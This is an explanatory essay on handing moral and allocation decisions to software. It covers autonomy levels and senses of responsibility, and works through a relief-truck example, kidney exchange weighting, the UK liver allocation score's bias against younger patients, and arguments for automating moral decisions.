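# Delegating Moral and Allocation Decisions to Autonomous Systems: Responsibility and Shared Decision-Making

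## What it means to hand a moral decision to a machine

Delegating a moral decision to a machine means letting software settle a question whose answer leaves some people better off and others worse off. Hospitals use software to match donated organs to patients, and relief agencies use it to plan deliveries. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how far this should go. Their disagreement is partly about values and partly about words, because "deciding" and "being responsible" can each mean several things, and one can be true without the others.

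An example helps to separate them. After a flood, a relief depot has one truck, and more settlements have asked for water and medicine than it can reach before dark. A large camp is near the paved road. A hamlet with a small clinic is at the top of a valley, and a trip there takes most of an afternoon. Until last month, a dispatcher planned the trips with a map and a telephone. Now the agency that runs the depot has bought planning software. Who decides which settlement waits?

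### Four ways to connect the software to the truck

The answer depends on what the agency allows the software to do. It has four basic options:

- The machine advises. The software proposes a plan, and the dispatcher makes up her own mind and sends the truck.
- The machine decides and a person may veto. The plan goes to the driver after a short delay unless the dispatcher stops it.
- The machine decides within limits that people set. The depot's manager has ruled beforehand that, say, no settlement may go two days running without water, and the software picks among the plans that respect the rule.
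- The machine decides alone. The dispatcher learns afterwards where the truck went.

Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. It applies a five-level version to AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as answer questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out levels for software security work, puts the critical line between a person approving each action and a person setting limits in advance and supervising what the system does within them.

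Requiring the dispatcher's approval is stricter than giving her a veto, because if she doesn't respond, the truck stays in the yard instead of leaving. The difference matters at the end of a long shift, when she may not respond. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also confines the envelope to actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences. Few relief trips meet both conditions, since a truck can turn round but the lost time can't be recovered.

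The depot could run the same program in any of the four ways, and somebody at the agency chooses which. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. The paper leaves open how to keep an approver from rubber-stamping. If a dispatcher approves every plan without reviewing it, the machine in practice decides alone, even though the dispatcher has a formal veto.

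### Using a tool and delegating to an agent

Delegation is giving another person or system the authority to settle a decision, not just asking it for advice. The depot therefore delegates something under every arrangement except the one in which the software only advises. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, stresses that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into parts, and so raises the question of accountability for the outcome.

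The step from advice to delegation can be hard to see from the outside. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that a chat interface looks like conversation, while delegation in day-to-day operations looks like control. Yet a planner that answers a dispatcher's questions may need only one extra permission to send orders to the driver.

An autonomous system is a system that selects actions in situations its makers did not individually foresee, without a person approving each action. An allocation decision is a decision about who receives a scarce good or service, in what order, and who is worse off as a result. Choosing the route shown on the depot's screen is an allocation decision because if the truck goes to the camp first, the hamlet has to wait longer.

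Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, draws on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci to explain why delegating a decision to software differs from using a tool such as a map. Di Nucci distinguishes cooking with utensils and machines from having someone cook for you. A person uses a tool to carry out a choice, whereas a delegate makes the choice in that person's place. A washing machine is still a tool when it runs unattended, because its owner chose the temperature and its engineers specified what it would do. Porter argues that human instructions do not fully determine how an autonomous system behaves.

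Porter credits Vincent Müller with the objection that using these machines may be just more automation, not delegation. Human delegates accept their task and carry it out intentionally, and machines do neither. Porter replies that the system need not decide in the full sense. It could work mindlessly, as long as it does the job that a human decision-maker would otherwise have done.

That reply seems right for the depot. Porter's distinction between the two kinds of machine fits it less well, because Porter groups software that follows explicit rules with the washing machine. An engineer can write all of a route planner's rules by hand, and the planner can still produce a plan that nobody at the company imagined. It stands in for the dispatcher because no person weighed the hamlet against the camp, and this is true whether or not the program learned from data.

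Vague instructions leave even more of the moral decision to the machine. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents work from vague requests in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion over the task. If the manager asks an agent to send supplies to whoever needs them most, the agent's plan will rely on some definition of "need", and the manager may never learn which one.

### Six senses of "responsible"

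The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a reckless and incompetent captain whose ship sank. In the retelling on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), "responsibility" refers to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. People use the word just as loosely when they argue about machines, and six of its senses matter in those arguments.

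| Sense | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened |
| Forward-looking responsibility | Having a duty to see that something comes about or does not |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for a past act or outcome |
| Answerability | Being a proper person to ask for an explanation and justification of one's part in an outcome, whether or not one is to blame |
| Accountability | Standing under an arrangement in which others can demand an account and impose consequences |
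| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment for harm, sometimes without fault |

Suppose the dispatcher at the depot can veto the software's plan. The software assigns the truck to the camp, the dispatcher does not veto the plan, and a man in the hamlet dies because the clinic has run out of insulin. The clinic had reported the shortage, but a faulty data feed showed its shelves as full.

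The driver is a cause of the death, at least in the limited sense that a trip up the valley would have saved the man. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) requires only that someone be a cause, not the main one. The software and the data feed also meet that test. But nobody would blame the driver, who didn't know about the clinic's shortage.

The depot's manager was in the capital that day and took no part in the trip, but she still has a forward-looking responsibility for supplying the settlements. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) uses Robert Goodin's account of what this involves. The responsible person must be satisfied that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that it still works, and change or replace it when it doesn't. The process need not consist of her own actions, so the manager can hand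 the planning to software and keep this responsibility in full, provided she goes on checking. A man may still die even though she has fulfilled her responsibility, and the supplies may happen to arrive even though she has neglected it for months.

The dead man's sister may fairly ask the dispatcher why she let the truck go. The dispatcher can answer that her screen showed full shelves, which clears her of blame but doesn't make the question improper. Van de Poel and Sand give a more everyday example. During a conversation, someone suddenly slaps the other person, who demands to know why. The slap turns out to have been caused by a kind of seizure. It was reasonable to demand an explanation, even though the person who gave the slap is not to blame. They add that if the slap did real damage, that person ought to call a doctor, so a duty to repair harm (a moral one in this case) can exist without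 fault.

The sister can ask but cannot impose anything, whereas a ministry that licenses relief agencies can demand the depot's records and withdraw the licence. If the agency appoints a new director the week after the death, she will have to answer to the ministry for it. She is accountable for the death but not to blame, because she had no part in it. Software does not fit into this arrangement the way a person does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* points out that a human operator knows their conduct can affect their own future, which makes the delegation more stable even before anything goes wrong. When an AI system errs, it is the people around it who respond. The agency, for example, may restrict the planner or buy another one.

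If a technician carelessly broke the data feed, the technician may deserve blame while the agency compensates the family, because employers are commonly liable for the wrongs of their employees. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It complicates the scheme of Porter and colleagues, who list causal responsibility among the necessary conditions of liability. *What's my role?* (2024) allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.

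Authors use the term "accountability" differently. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving resentment and blame, while Van de Poel and Sand use "accountability" for owing an explanation, which is close to what other philosophers call answerability.

### What blame requires

Of the six, blameworthiness has the most demanding conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the two that philosophers usually accept. Roughly, the person must have been able to influence the outcome (the control condition) and to foresee it (the knowledge condition).

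In one of Porter's cases, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car when a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. Striped shadows on the road delay the car's sensors. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time to respond, and it hits the child. She did not have enough control to prevent the collision, however closely she was watching.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John controls his action but doesn't know what it will do. He presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance excuses him, but only within limits. If he had walked past a conspicuous sign saying what the button does, most philosophers would consider his ignorance his own fault, and it would no longer fully excuse him. The same applies to a dispatcher who switched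 off the stock alarms because they annoyed her.

Blame may not require the ability to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* discusses an example by Harry Frankfurt in which Black is ready to make Jones perform an action if Jones shows signs of holding back. Jones goes ahead unprompted, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible for it. The example is contested, but many writers on machines follow John Fischer and Mark Ravizza in requiring only what they call guidance control, which means that the action has to come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons.

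Delegating a task reduces a person's control over how it is done. Porter describes a boss who leaves an employee to arrange a meeting. She can state her preferences beforehand and complain afterwards if the room has no daylight, but she no longer guides the choices the employee makes along the way. The more of the planning the depot's software takes over, the more the dispatcher's position resembles the boss's. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

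Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require a belief that an event of just this kind could follow, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. This matters a great deal for allocation decisions, because anyone who sends out a single truck while several places are waiting knows that somebody will go short. The dispatcher did not know who, or that it would kill him. She may have known enough to meet the condition on the looser view, but she did not on the stricter one. Even on the looser view, she would be to blame only if her choice was wrong, and serving the camp first may well have been right given the information she had.

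### Three separate questions

When people in the hamlet hear why the truck went elsewhere, some will say that a machine should never have made that decision. They could mean several things.

One reason not to let machines make moral decisions is that they may make them badly. Tomašev and colleagues argue along these lines that fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, which people may never choose to permit because present agents severely lack the capacity to make them. This argument rests on competence, so it weakens as the systems improve.

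Or they could mean that nobody is responsible now that the man is dead. Whether it is acceptable to let a machine decide is a separate question from who is responsible if it does. The agency might have been right to delegate, because the software gets medicine to more people than the dispatcher ever did, and there might still be no one who deserves blame for this death. The delegation might also have been a mistake from the start, even if a manager signed for every plan and the agency paid every claim.

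A few might mean something else. They could accept that the software chooses better than the dispatcher, know exactly whom to question and whom to sue, and still believe that a human being owed it to them to look at their request before turning it down. If they are right, neither better software nor a generous settlement would resolve the complaint. Otherwise, any remaining complaint must be about the quality of the software's choices or the people who answer for them.

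## How logistics and allocation decisions contain moral choices

A route planner has the seemingly technical task of finding the best set of trips for a truck, given a map and a list of requests. Someone has to define "best", and when the truck can't reach everyone, any definition favours some people over others. The relief depot example is small enough to show this by hand.

### One truck, two places

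Suppose the truck has six hours of driving left today and carries 100 rations a trip, one per person. Town A has 400 people who are moderately short of food, and a round trip there takes one hour. Village B has 100 people who are severely short, and a round trip takes four hours. If the truck goes to B, it has time for only two trips to A, so the depot manager's two serious options are to supply everyone in A, or everyone in B and half of A.

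| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | Four to A | Two to A, one to B |
| Driving time | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| People served in A | 400 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| People served in B | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Total served | 400 | 300 |
| Share served in the worse-served place | 0% | 50% |

Planning software picks the plan that scores best on its objective function, the formula it maximizes or minimizes. If the formula counts the people who get a ration, plan 1 wins by 400 to 300. It also wins if the formula measures fuel per ration.

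Counting people gives severe and moderate cases equal weight. Suppose the agency instead counts a ration for a severely short person as *w* times a ration for a moderately short one. Plan 1 still scores 400, but Plan 2 scores 200 + 100*w*, which is more than 400 when *w* is above 2. With the same truck, road and food, the village gets nothing if *w* is 1.9, but if *w* is 2.1 it gets all it needs and 200 people in the town go without.

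The parameter *w* expresses a moral judgement, so the agency can't find it by measuring anything. A nutritionist could help by estimating how many people in each place would fall ill or die without a ration. But the agency would still have to decide how one death compares with a hungry week for a great many people, and whether the worst off deserve extra weight just because they are worst off. Leaving *w* out wouldn't make the agency neutral, because a formula that simply counts people sets *w* to 1.

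The manager might prefer a rule without weights, such as making the share served in the worse-served place as large as possible. Under that rule the manager would choose plan 2, because that share is 50% under plan 2 and zero under the other plan. The manager would also have to choose plan 2 if the village had only five inhabitants, no hungrier than anyone else, and serving them meant that 200 people in the town went without.

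The agency could instead draw lots between the plans. If it chooses plan 1 with probability *p*, each villager has a 1 − *p* chance of a ration. Each person in the town gets a ration under plan 1 and has a 1/2 chance of one under plan 2, assuming the agency also draws lots for the 200 rations, so their overall chance is (1 + *p*)/2. The villagers' and townspeople's chances are equal when *p* is 1/3, which gives all 500 people a 2/3 chance of a ration.

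This lottery never scores higher than the better plan under a formula that adds up weighted rations. Its expected score lies between the scores of the two plans, except at *w* = 2, where all three are equal. The lottery gives everyone the same chance, but the sum doesn't include that. Whether the agency should care about equal chances is another moral question. They seem fair when claims are equal, but the villagers can argue that their claims are stronger because they are hungrier.

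People made other judgements before the calculations began. They decided where to draw the line between "moderate" and "severe". They chose full rations, although plan 2 would reach all 500 people with half rations in the town. They also limited the driver to six hours, although eight would be enough to serve everyone in full. That limit may be right, but it puts the driver's protection ahead of people who are waiting for food.

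### Kidney exchange

The depot's options fit in a table. In kidney exchange there are far too many to list, and software already does the choosing.

Someone with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to give a kidney but isn't a medical match. Two such pairs can help each other if each donor matches the other pair's patient. Three pairs can do the same in a cycle, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Because the operations are simultaneous, exchanges keep cycles short, typically to at most two, three or four pairs. A donor with no patient of their own can also start a chain, in which each patient's own donor gives to a patient further along.

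Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out the standard mathematical form of the problem. Let *C* be the set of all permitted cycles and chains. For each one, *x<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if the exchange carries it out and 0 if not, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the sum of the weights of its transplants. The software then solves

$$\max \sum_{c \in C} w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \,:\, v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v.$$

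The constraint is that no pair may join more than one cycle or chain, because no donor can give more than one kidney. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the software maximises the number of transplants. Once cycles of three or more pairs are allowed, the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that the computation required can grow extremely fast as the pool gets larger.

Most working exchanges don't give every transplant the same weight. A committee sets the weights, often in an opaque and ad hoc way, according to Freedman and colleagues. The American policy they discuss takes many factors into account. For example, it looks at whether the patient was once an organ donor and at which hospital entered the pair.

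Even equal weights leave choices open. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. Either swap produces two transplants, so the formula scores them equally, and which of the two type B patients gets a kidney depends on details of the solver that nobody chose for moral reasons.

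### Asking the public for the weights

Freedman and colleagues wanted to replace such accidents with judgements that people actually hold. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had given it as an example, which probably raised its count. Health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next, followed by having dependents, with 18 mentions in favour.

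The researchers then used the top three attributes to create eight fictional patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 participants saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who in each pair should get a single kidney. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy won 94% of the comparisons, while the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6.4%. Heavy drinking reduced a patient's chance of being chosen more than cancer in remission did.

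To turn the answers into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. It gives each patient *i* a score *p<sub>i</sub>* such that the probability of a respondent choosing *i* over *j* is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

The most preferred patient's score was set at 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second. The least preferred patient scored about 0.003.

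Freedman and colleagues use these scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*, with all weights equal. It then solves the problem again with the scores as weights, under the extra condition that at least *Q* patients get a kidney. Putting the scores straight into the objective function would be a mistake, because the software could then save one favoured patient and let four others wait. Four patients with a score of 0.236 add up to 0.944, which is less than the favoured patient's score. No participant was asked to choose between one patient and four. The scores reflect how consistently people preferred one patient to another, and nearly everyone can share a weak preference.

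The researchers tested this in 20 simulations of five years each, with a pool modelled on the US exchange. The ordinary program and the adapted one both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one, which used the scores to break ties, matched the most preferred patients nearly twice as often as the least preferred. The difference was mainly among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The size of the scores hardly mattered, since the results barely changed when the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order.

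Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on, for instance, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real policy would need to distinguish more than two ages and give patients, donors and surgeons a say. The researchers also made a moral choice themselves by having the program always maximize the number of transplants, whoever the patients are. They didn't ask participants about this choice, though most people would probably agree with it.

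### Choosing from a shortlist

Conitzer argues in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that a hospital doesn't keep the moral judgement in human hands by having software find good matchings and a committee pick one. The argument concerns whether the moral part of the decision can be separated from the computing at all. Conitzer, who also worked on the kidney study, gives several other reasons for automating moral decisions, including speed and scale.

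The committee can't review every reasonable matching, because the number grows exponentially with the size of the pool, and searching through them was the reason for bringing in the software. It therefore sees only a selection, and the software needs some standard for making it. If that standard ignores what matters morally, nothing guarantees that the selection will include a good matching, let alone the best one. So some moral reasoning has to happen before the committee meets.

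The number of possible choices grows quickly. An exchange might have ten pairs with a type A patient and a type B donor, and twenty pairs with a type B patient and a type A donor. If only blood type mattered, there would be 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty get to swap, all with the same number of transplants. A committee that considered one option per minute, day and night, would need about four months to get through them all.

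Short lists can go wrong too. Suppose the depot's software shows the dispatcher the two plans that feed the most people, and breaks ties in favour of less driving. Plan 1 comes first, with 400 people. Plan 2 feeds 300, but so does a plan that makes only three trips to the town. That plan takes three hours instead of six, so the software shows it in place of Plan 2. The dispatcher can then choose only between four trips to the town and three, and the village gets nothing however carefully she chooses.

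Both examples have remedies. The committee could rank the twenty patients in an afternoon and give the swaps to the top ten, instead of reading 184,756 lists. The depot could use its software to find the best plan under each of several objectives, and then the dispatcher would see plan 2. Conitzer also points out that people could work out a matching themselves and compare it with the software's. This would show when the software's matching is worse than theirs, but not when both miss a better one. The ranking and the list of plans work only because somebody has already decided which considerations they must reflect. They move the moral judgement to an earlier stage, which is more or less what Conitzer says has to happen.

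### Leaving the machine only the arithmetic

If the judgement has to come first, perhaps people can make all of it at that stage by writing down the objective. The software would then only find the option that scores highest, and would make no moral decisions itself. Of the depot's four options, this is the one where the machine decides within limits that people set, and those limits would include a complete statement of what to aim for.

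Conitzer's argument doesn't rule out the tie-breaking scheme. It shows that people can't leave their moral reasoning until the end, and the scheme is an attempt to do that reasoning at the start. The scheme is also attractive because people can publish a written objective and argue about it, which is hard to do with a dispatcher's hunches.

The objective has to settle cases its designers never considered, and a ranking of patients isn't always enough to do this. For example, two equally large matchings might differ only in that one includes the patients ranked first and fourth, while the other includes those ranked second and third. The ranking alone doesn't determine which is better. The first matching wins by 1.07 to 0.34 on the survey's scores, but the two tie exactly on the evenly spaced numbers, which preserve the same order. Such cases evidently made little difference to the overall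 rates in the simulations, but they would matter a great deal to the four patients. Whoever picks the numbers decides between those patients without knowing it.

The machine works out what people's instructions imply, so it seems wrong to say that it makes a moral choice here. But those implications can surprise the people who gave the instructions, so the fact that they set the objective doesn't mean that anybody weighed the result. The formula also may not match what the people who wrote it meant. The UK has been testing this on real patients since 2018.

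### The UK's liver score

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver in the UK, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). About half of the livers from deceased donors come from people who died of a brain injury, and a national scheme offers these to named patients. The scheme ranks most adults on the list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which software calculates again for each new liver. The score is the difference between how long the software predicts a patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

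People chose this aim deliberately. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) recounts that a working group, set up in 2013, had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the time a patient joined it. In 2014 the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service could instead have prioritised the sickest patients (need) or those likely to live longest with the new liver (utility). Benefit combines the two. The charity says that the goals can't all be given equal weight, because a different patient would be chosen under each.

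People set the rules around the score as well as the score itself. Certain patients, such as those whose liver has suddenly failed, come ahead of everyone the score ranks. A surgeon may turn down a liver but may not choose another patient at the hospital to receive it. Doctors could make that choice for a few months in 2020, when the pandemic led the service to let hospitals consider any of their patients for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*.

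The score disadvantaged younger patients even though it was based on years of life gained. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace this to a single technical decision. The score counts survival only up to five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 more years and the older one 14. Counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2 and the older one 4, so the liver goes to the 65-year-old.

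The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found that her doctors knew little about the score, that no physician could override it and that she couldn't appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Narayanan and colleagues add that research published in 2024 confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

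*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, compared the scheme with the arrangement it replaced, under which livers went to hospitals by region and then to patients by estimated need. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the new scheme's first two years, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, though they suspect that national sharing of livers, or a better estimate of who is in danger, explains the gain. With the cap in place, nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years, so the score mostly reflects how soon a patient would die without one. This is closer to the "need" goal than to the one the service said it had chosen, though it might satisfy someone who thinks livers should go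 to those in the most immediate danger.

People set the objective and the software calculated it correctly, but the ranking still wasn't what the stated aim would lead anyone to expect. The decision that mattered most to younger patients looked like a question about data. It would be unfair to blame the machine for that decision, but it would also be a stretch to say that the working group had weighed the interests of younger and older patients and chosen to favor the older ones.

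When people delegate an allocation to a formula that depends on predictions, they hand over judgements about facts as well as the calculation. A different fault arose from such a judgement. The model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. Nobody intended this, and it doesn't follow from any view about who deserves a liver. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it happened because the developers built separate models for the two groups from separate data. The service revised the score in 2022. Even people who have agreed on every value in a formula still have to check its predictions.

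Narayanan and colleagues also worry about which considerations get into formulas. Automation makes officials state their criteria, which lets others debate them, but it favours considerations that are easy to count. No committee, they say, would want to decide how large a penalty to impose on patients who drank. The participants in the kidney survey, who were paid a dollar each, did impose one, and it helped determine who got a kidney in the simulations. If officials find such a question too uncomfortable to answer openly, it is not obviously better to hand it to anonymous respondents or a statistical model.

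The service has since reviewed the liver scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the review committee's draft report, lists the draft's main recommendations: a score based on need, including quality of life if possible; no use of age as an unadjusted factor; extra points for certain diagnoses; an appeals process; and a public tool for calculating scores. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease that is typically diagnosed when patients are in their twenties or thirties. It wants hospitals to keep control of the other half of the livers, which come from donors whose hearts had stopped, until the new system has proved fair, because doctors have used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made to the scheme. People who set a system's objective have little control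 if they can't change it when it turns out to be wrong.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 was still based on transplant benefit. The committee had finished its work by the end of that year, and the redesign began 2026 in what Manas (2025) called the implementation phase in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

The same service acted faster on hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the service announced on December 2, 2026 that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. The old rule put children behind adults in the queue for those hearts, which was easy to recognise and object to. The liver score had no rule putting the young behind the old, and Meredith discovered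 how it treated young patients by using a web calculator that a surgeon's team had built.

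## Reasons for letting machines make some moral decisions

Conitzer gives seven reasons to automate some moral decisions despite the trouble with the liver score, but doesn't claim that any of them settles the matter. One comes from kidney exchange, where people can't fully separate the moral reasoning from the computing. The others are speed, scale, cost, better prediction, a process that outsiders can check, and human weakness. Several of these reasons support less than full delegation.

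### Too little time or too many decisions

To illustrate the need for speed, Conitzer describes a self-driving car with an accident happening right in front of it. Braking hard endangers the people inside, while swerving risks hitting a car in the next lane. Conitzer argues that something must choose within a second or so, and that no person can choose well in that time. Handing control to a passenger who hasn't been watching the road wouldn't help, as in the case of Jacinta.

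If both premises hold, the machine has to make the choice at that moment. People can still write a rule for it beforehand, such as never leaving the lane to protect the passengers, so the argument supports limited delegation at least as well as full delegation. The risk is severe because nobody can review the decision before it takes effect, and Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be.

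One could also reject the first premise and keep such cars off the road. Conitzer mentions this reply but doesn't pursue it. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, a review of the debate about machines that make moral decisions, Reiter, Norman and colleagues note a similar criticism of the claim that such machines are inevitable: regulation and public resistance can change which technologies spread. At the relief depot, the premise is false because a plan that takes the dispatcher ten minutes is fast enough.

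The argument from scale is that some decisions are too numerous for people to make each one themselves. An advertising system, for example, has to decide for each of millions of users whether to show a potentially sensitive ad. Each decision matters little, but together they matter a lot. Conitzer suggests that people review a sample, and review more often when the individual decisions are more important.

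The checks have to be large because serious mistakes may be rare. Suppose the software makes one in every 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who looks at 100 random decisions has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and needs to look at about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Some faults don't show up in single cases. Someone checking liver offers one by one would have found that each went to the patient with the highest score. The bias against younger patients appears only in a comparison of age groups.

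The argument from cost differs from the others because it can succeed even if the machine makes worse decisions than a person. Conitzer imagines a government health hotline whose callers would be better off speaking to a trained person immediately. Software answers them because it is cheaper, and it decides which callers get through to the few human staff. The government could spend the savings on teaching people how to avoid illness, for example. The argument therefore depends on the savings doing more good than the poorer service does harm. If the software mishandles 50 urgent calls a year, the education campaign has to prevent more harm than those mistakes cause, and it will probably benefit different people. A fixed rule, such as putting anyone with chest pain straight through to a nurse, might avoid much of the harm and keep most of the savings.

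### Better predictions

Software may predict the consequences of a decision better than people do. Conitzer gives the example of a system that designs drugs and must weigh a drug's likely benefits against its likely side effects. If consequences matter morally and the software predicts them better, people should use its predictions, but they can do so while making the decision themselves. Reiter and colleagues mention hospital software that helps nurses judge how severe a patient's condition is. A nurse can use that help and still decide who is seen first.

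The argument for taking software's advice supports delegating the decision to it only if people who have the software's predictions choose worse than the software would alone. Conitzer gives some support for this premise, noting that the software may be unable to explain its reasons and that an overworked doctor may not have time to study the treatment it proposes. The same facts make delegation more dangerous, because they also prevent people from checking the decision. Researchers can run a trial of a new drug before patients rely on it, but for a treatment tailored to one patient, a hospital can at best compare the software's earlier predictions with what happened. It never learns how those earlier patients would have done on a treatment the software didn't choose.

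Even perfect predictions wouldn't tell the depot's manager what *w*, the weight on severe hunger, should be.

### A process that outsiders can check

People who allocate scarce goods one case at a time may favour some applicants without noticing it, or take bribes. Software can't take a bribe, and auditors can test it on as many invented cases as they like. For example, they might alter only a patient's postcode and see whether the ranking changes. A committee is much harder to test this way, since its members would soon notice they were reading the same file again.

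This is mainly an argument for a fixed rule, which need not involve AI. A published table of points is easier to check than a model that learned its weights from data, and it may lose little accuracy. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used the past choices of 132 participants to train several programs to predict which of two patients people would choose for a kidney. The best language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) was right 76.7% of the time after training. A decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests to the patients' attributes, was right 77.6% of the time. The task had only three attributes, which made it easy for simple rules. Full kidney exchange still needs software to find the matching, whatever rule it follows.

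Audits work less well if people can overrule the system, because overrides bring back the discretion it was supposed to remove. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications for hardship grants, half from each of two districts, and its software approves 250 from each. Officials can overrule a refusal when they think a case deserves it, and they do so for 40 applicants, 35 of whom live in the officials' own district. That district ends up with 285 grants and the other with 255, although anyone who tests the software will find no bias. A record of the overrides would reveal the pattern, but officials may have a plausible reason for each one.

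Yet a ban on overruling leaves people stuck with the system's mistakes, as Sarah Meredith found with the liver score. Conitzer suggests a compromise in which a supermajority of human judges can overrule it. Suppose four out of five judges have to agree. If each independently has a 10% chance of backing an undeserving case, a bad override gets through about once in 2,200 attempts. But if each has a 70% chance of recognising a real mistake by the software, the panel corrects only 53% of such mistakes, compared with 70% for one judge acting alone. The compromise is much better at blocking favours than at correcting errors, although it would block fewer favours if the judges were friends who tended to back the same cases.

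### Human weakness

Conitzer also imagines software that can hold back an email written after a night of drinking. The email warns a friend about a man she has just been talking to. The sender will probably regret sending it in the morning, but the friend may be in danger, so the software has to weigh the regret against the danger.

The premise is that people predictably judge worse when they are drunk, tired, ill or personally involved. This is a reason to take the decision away from a particular person for a while, and a machine isn't the only alternative. Another person could look at the email, as Conitzer says, and a hospital can ask a doctor with no stake in the case. The argument favours a machine when nobody better placed is available. It also counts against relying on the tired person as a safeguard: a dispatcher who is too exhausted to plan the trips is probably too exhausted to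 check the software's plan. (Some philosophers think machines should also spare people tragic choices, in which every option leaves a real moral claim unmet, but that reason would apply even to someone who chooses well.)

### Being rated wise, agreeing with people and being right

Fast decisions are useful only if they are not terrible, and even the argument from cost requires that the machine not decide much worse than a person would. How well a route planner makes moral decisions depends on its objective function and its data. A language model can fill in the details of a vague instruction such as "help whoever needs it most", so researchers have tested such models' moral judgement directly.

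People often rate language models' moral reasoning highly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise in a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) had participants compare how six models and a group of non-philosophers responded to 12 short moral scenarios. Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also worked on that study, report that people judged the models' reasoning to be at a human level or better under favourable conditions.

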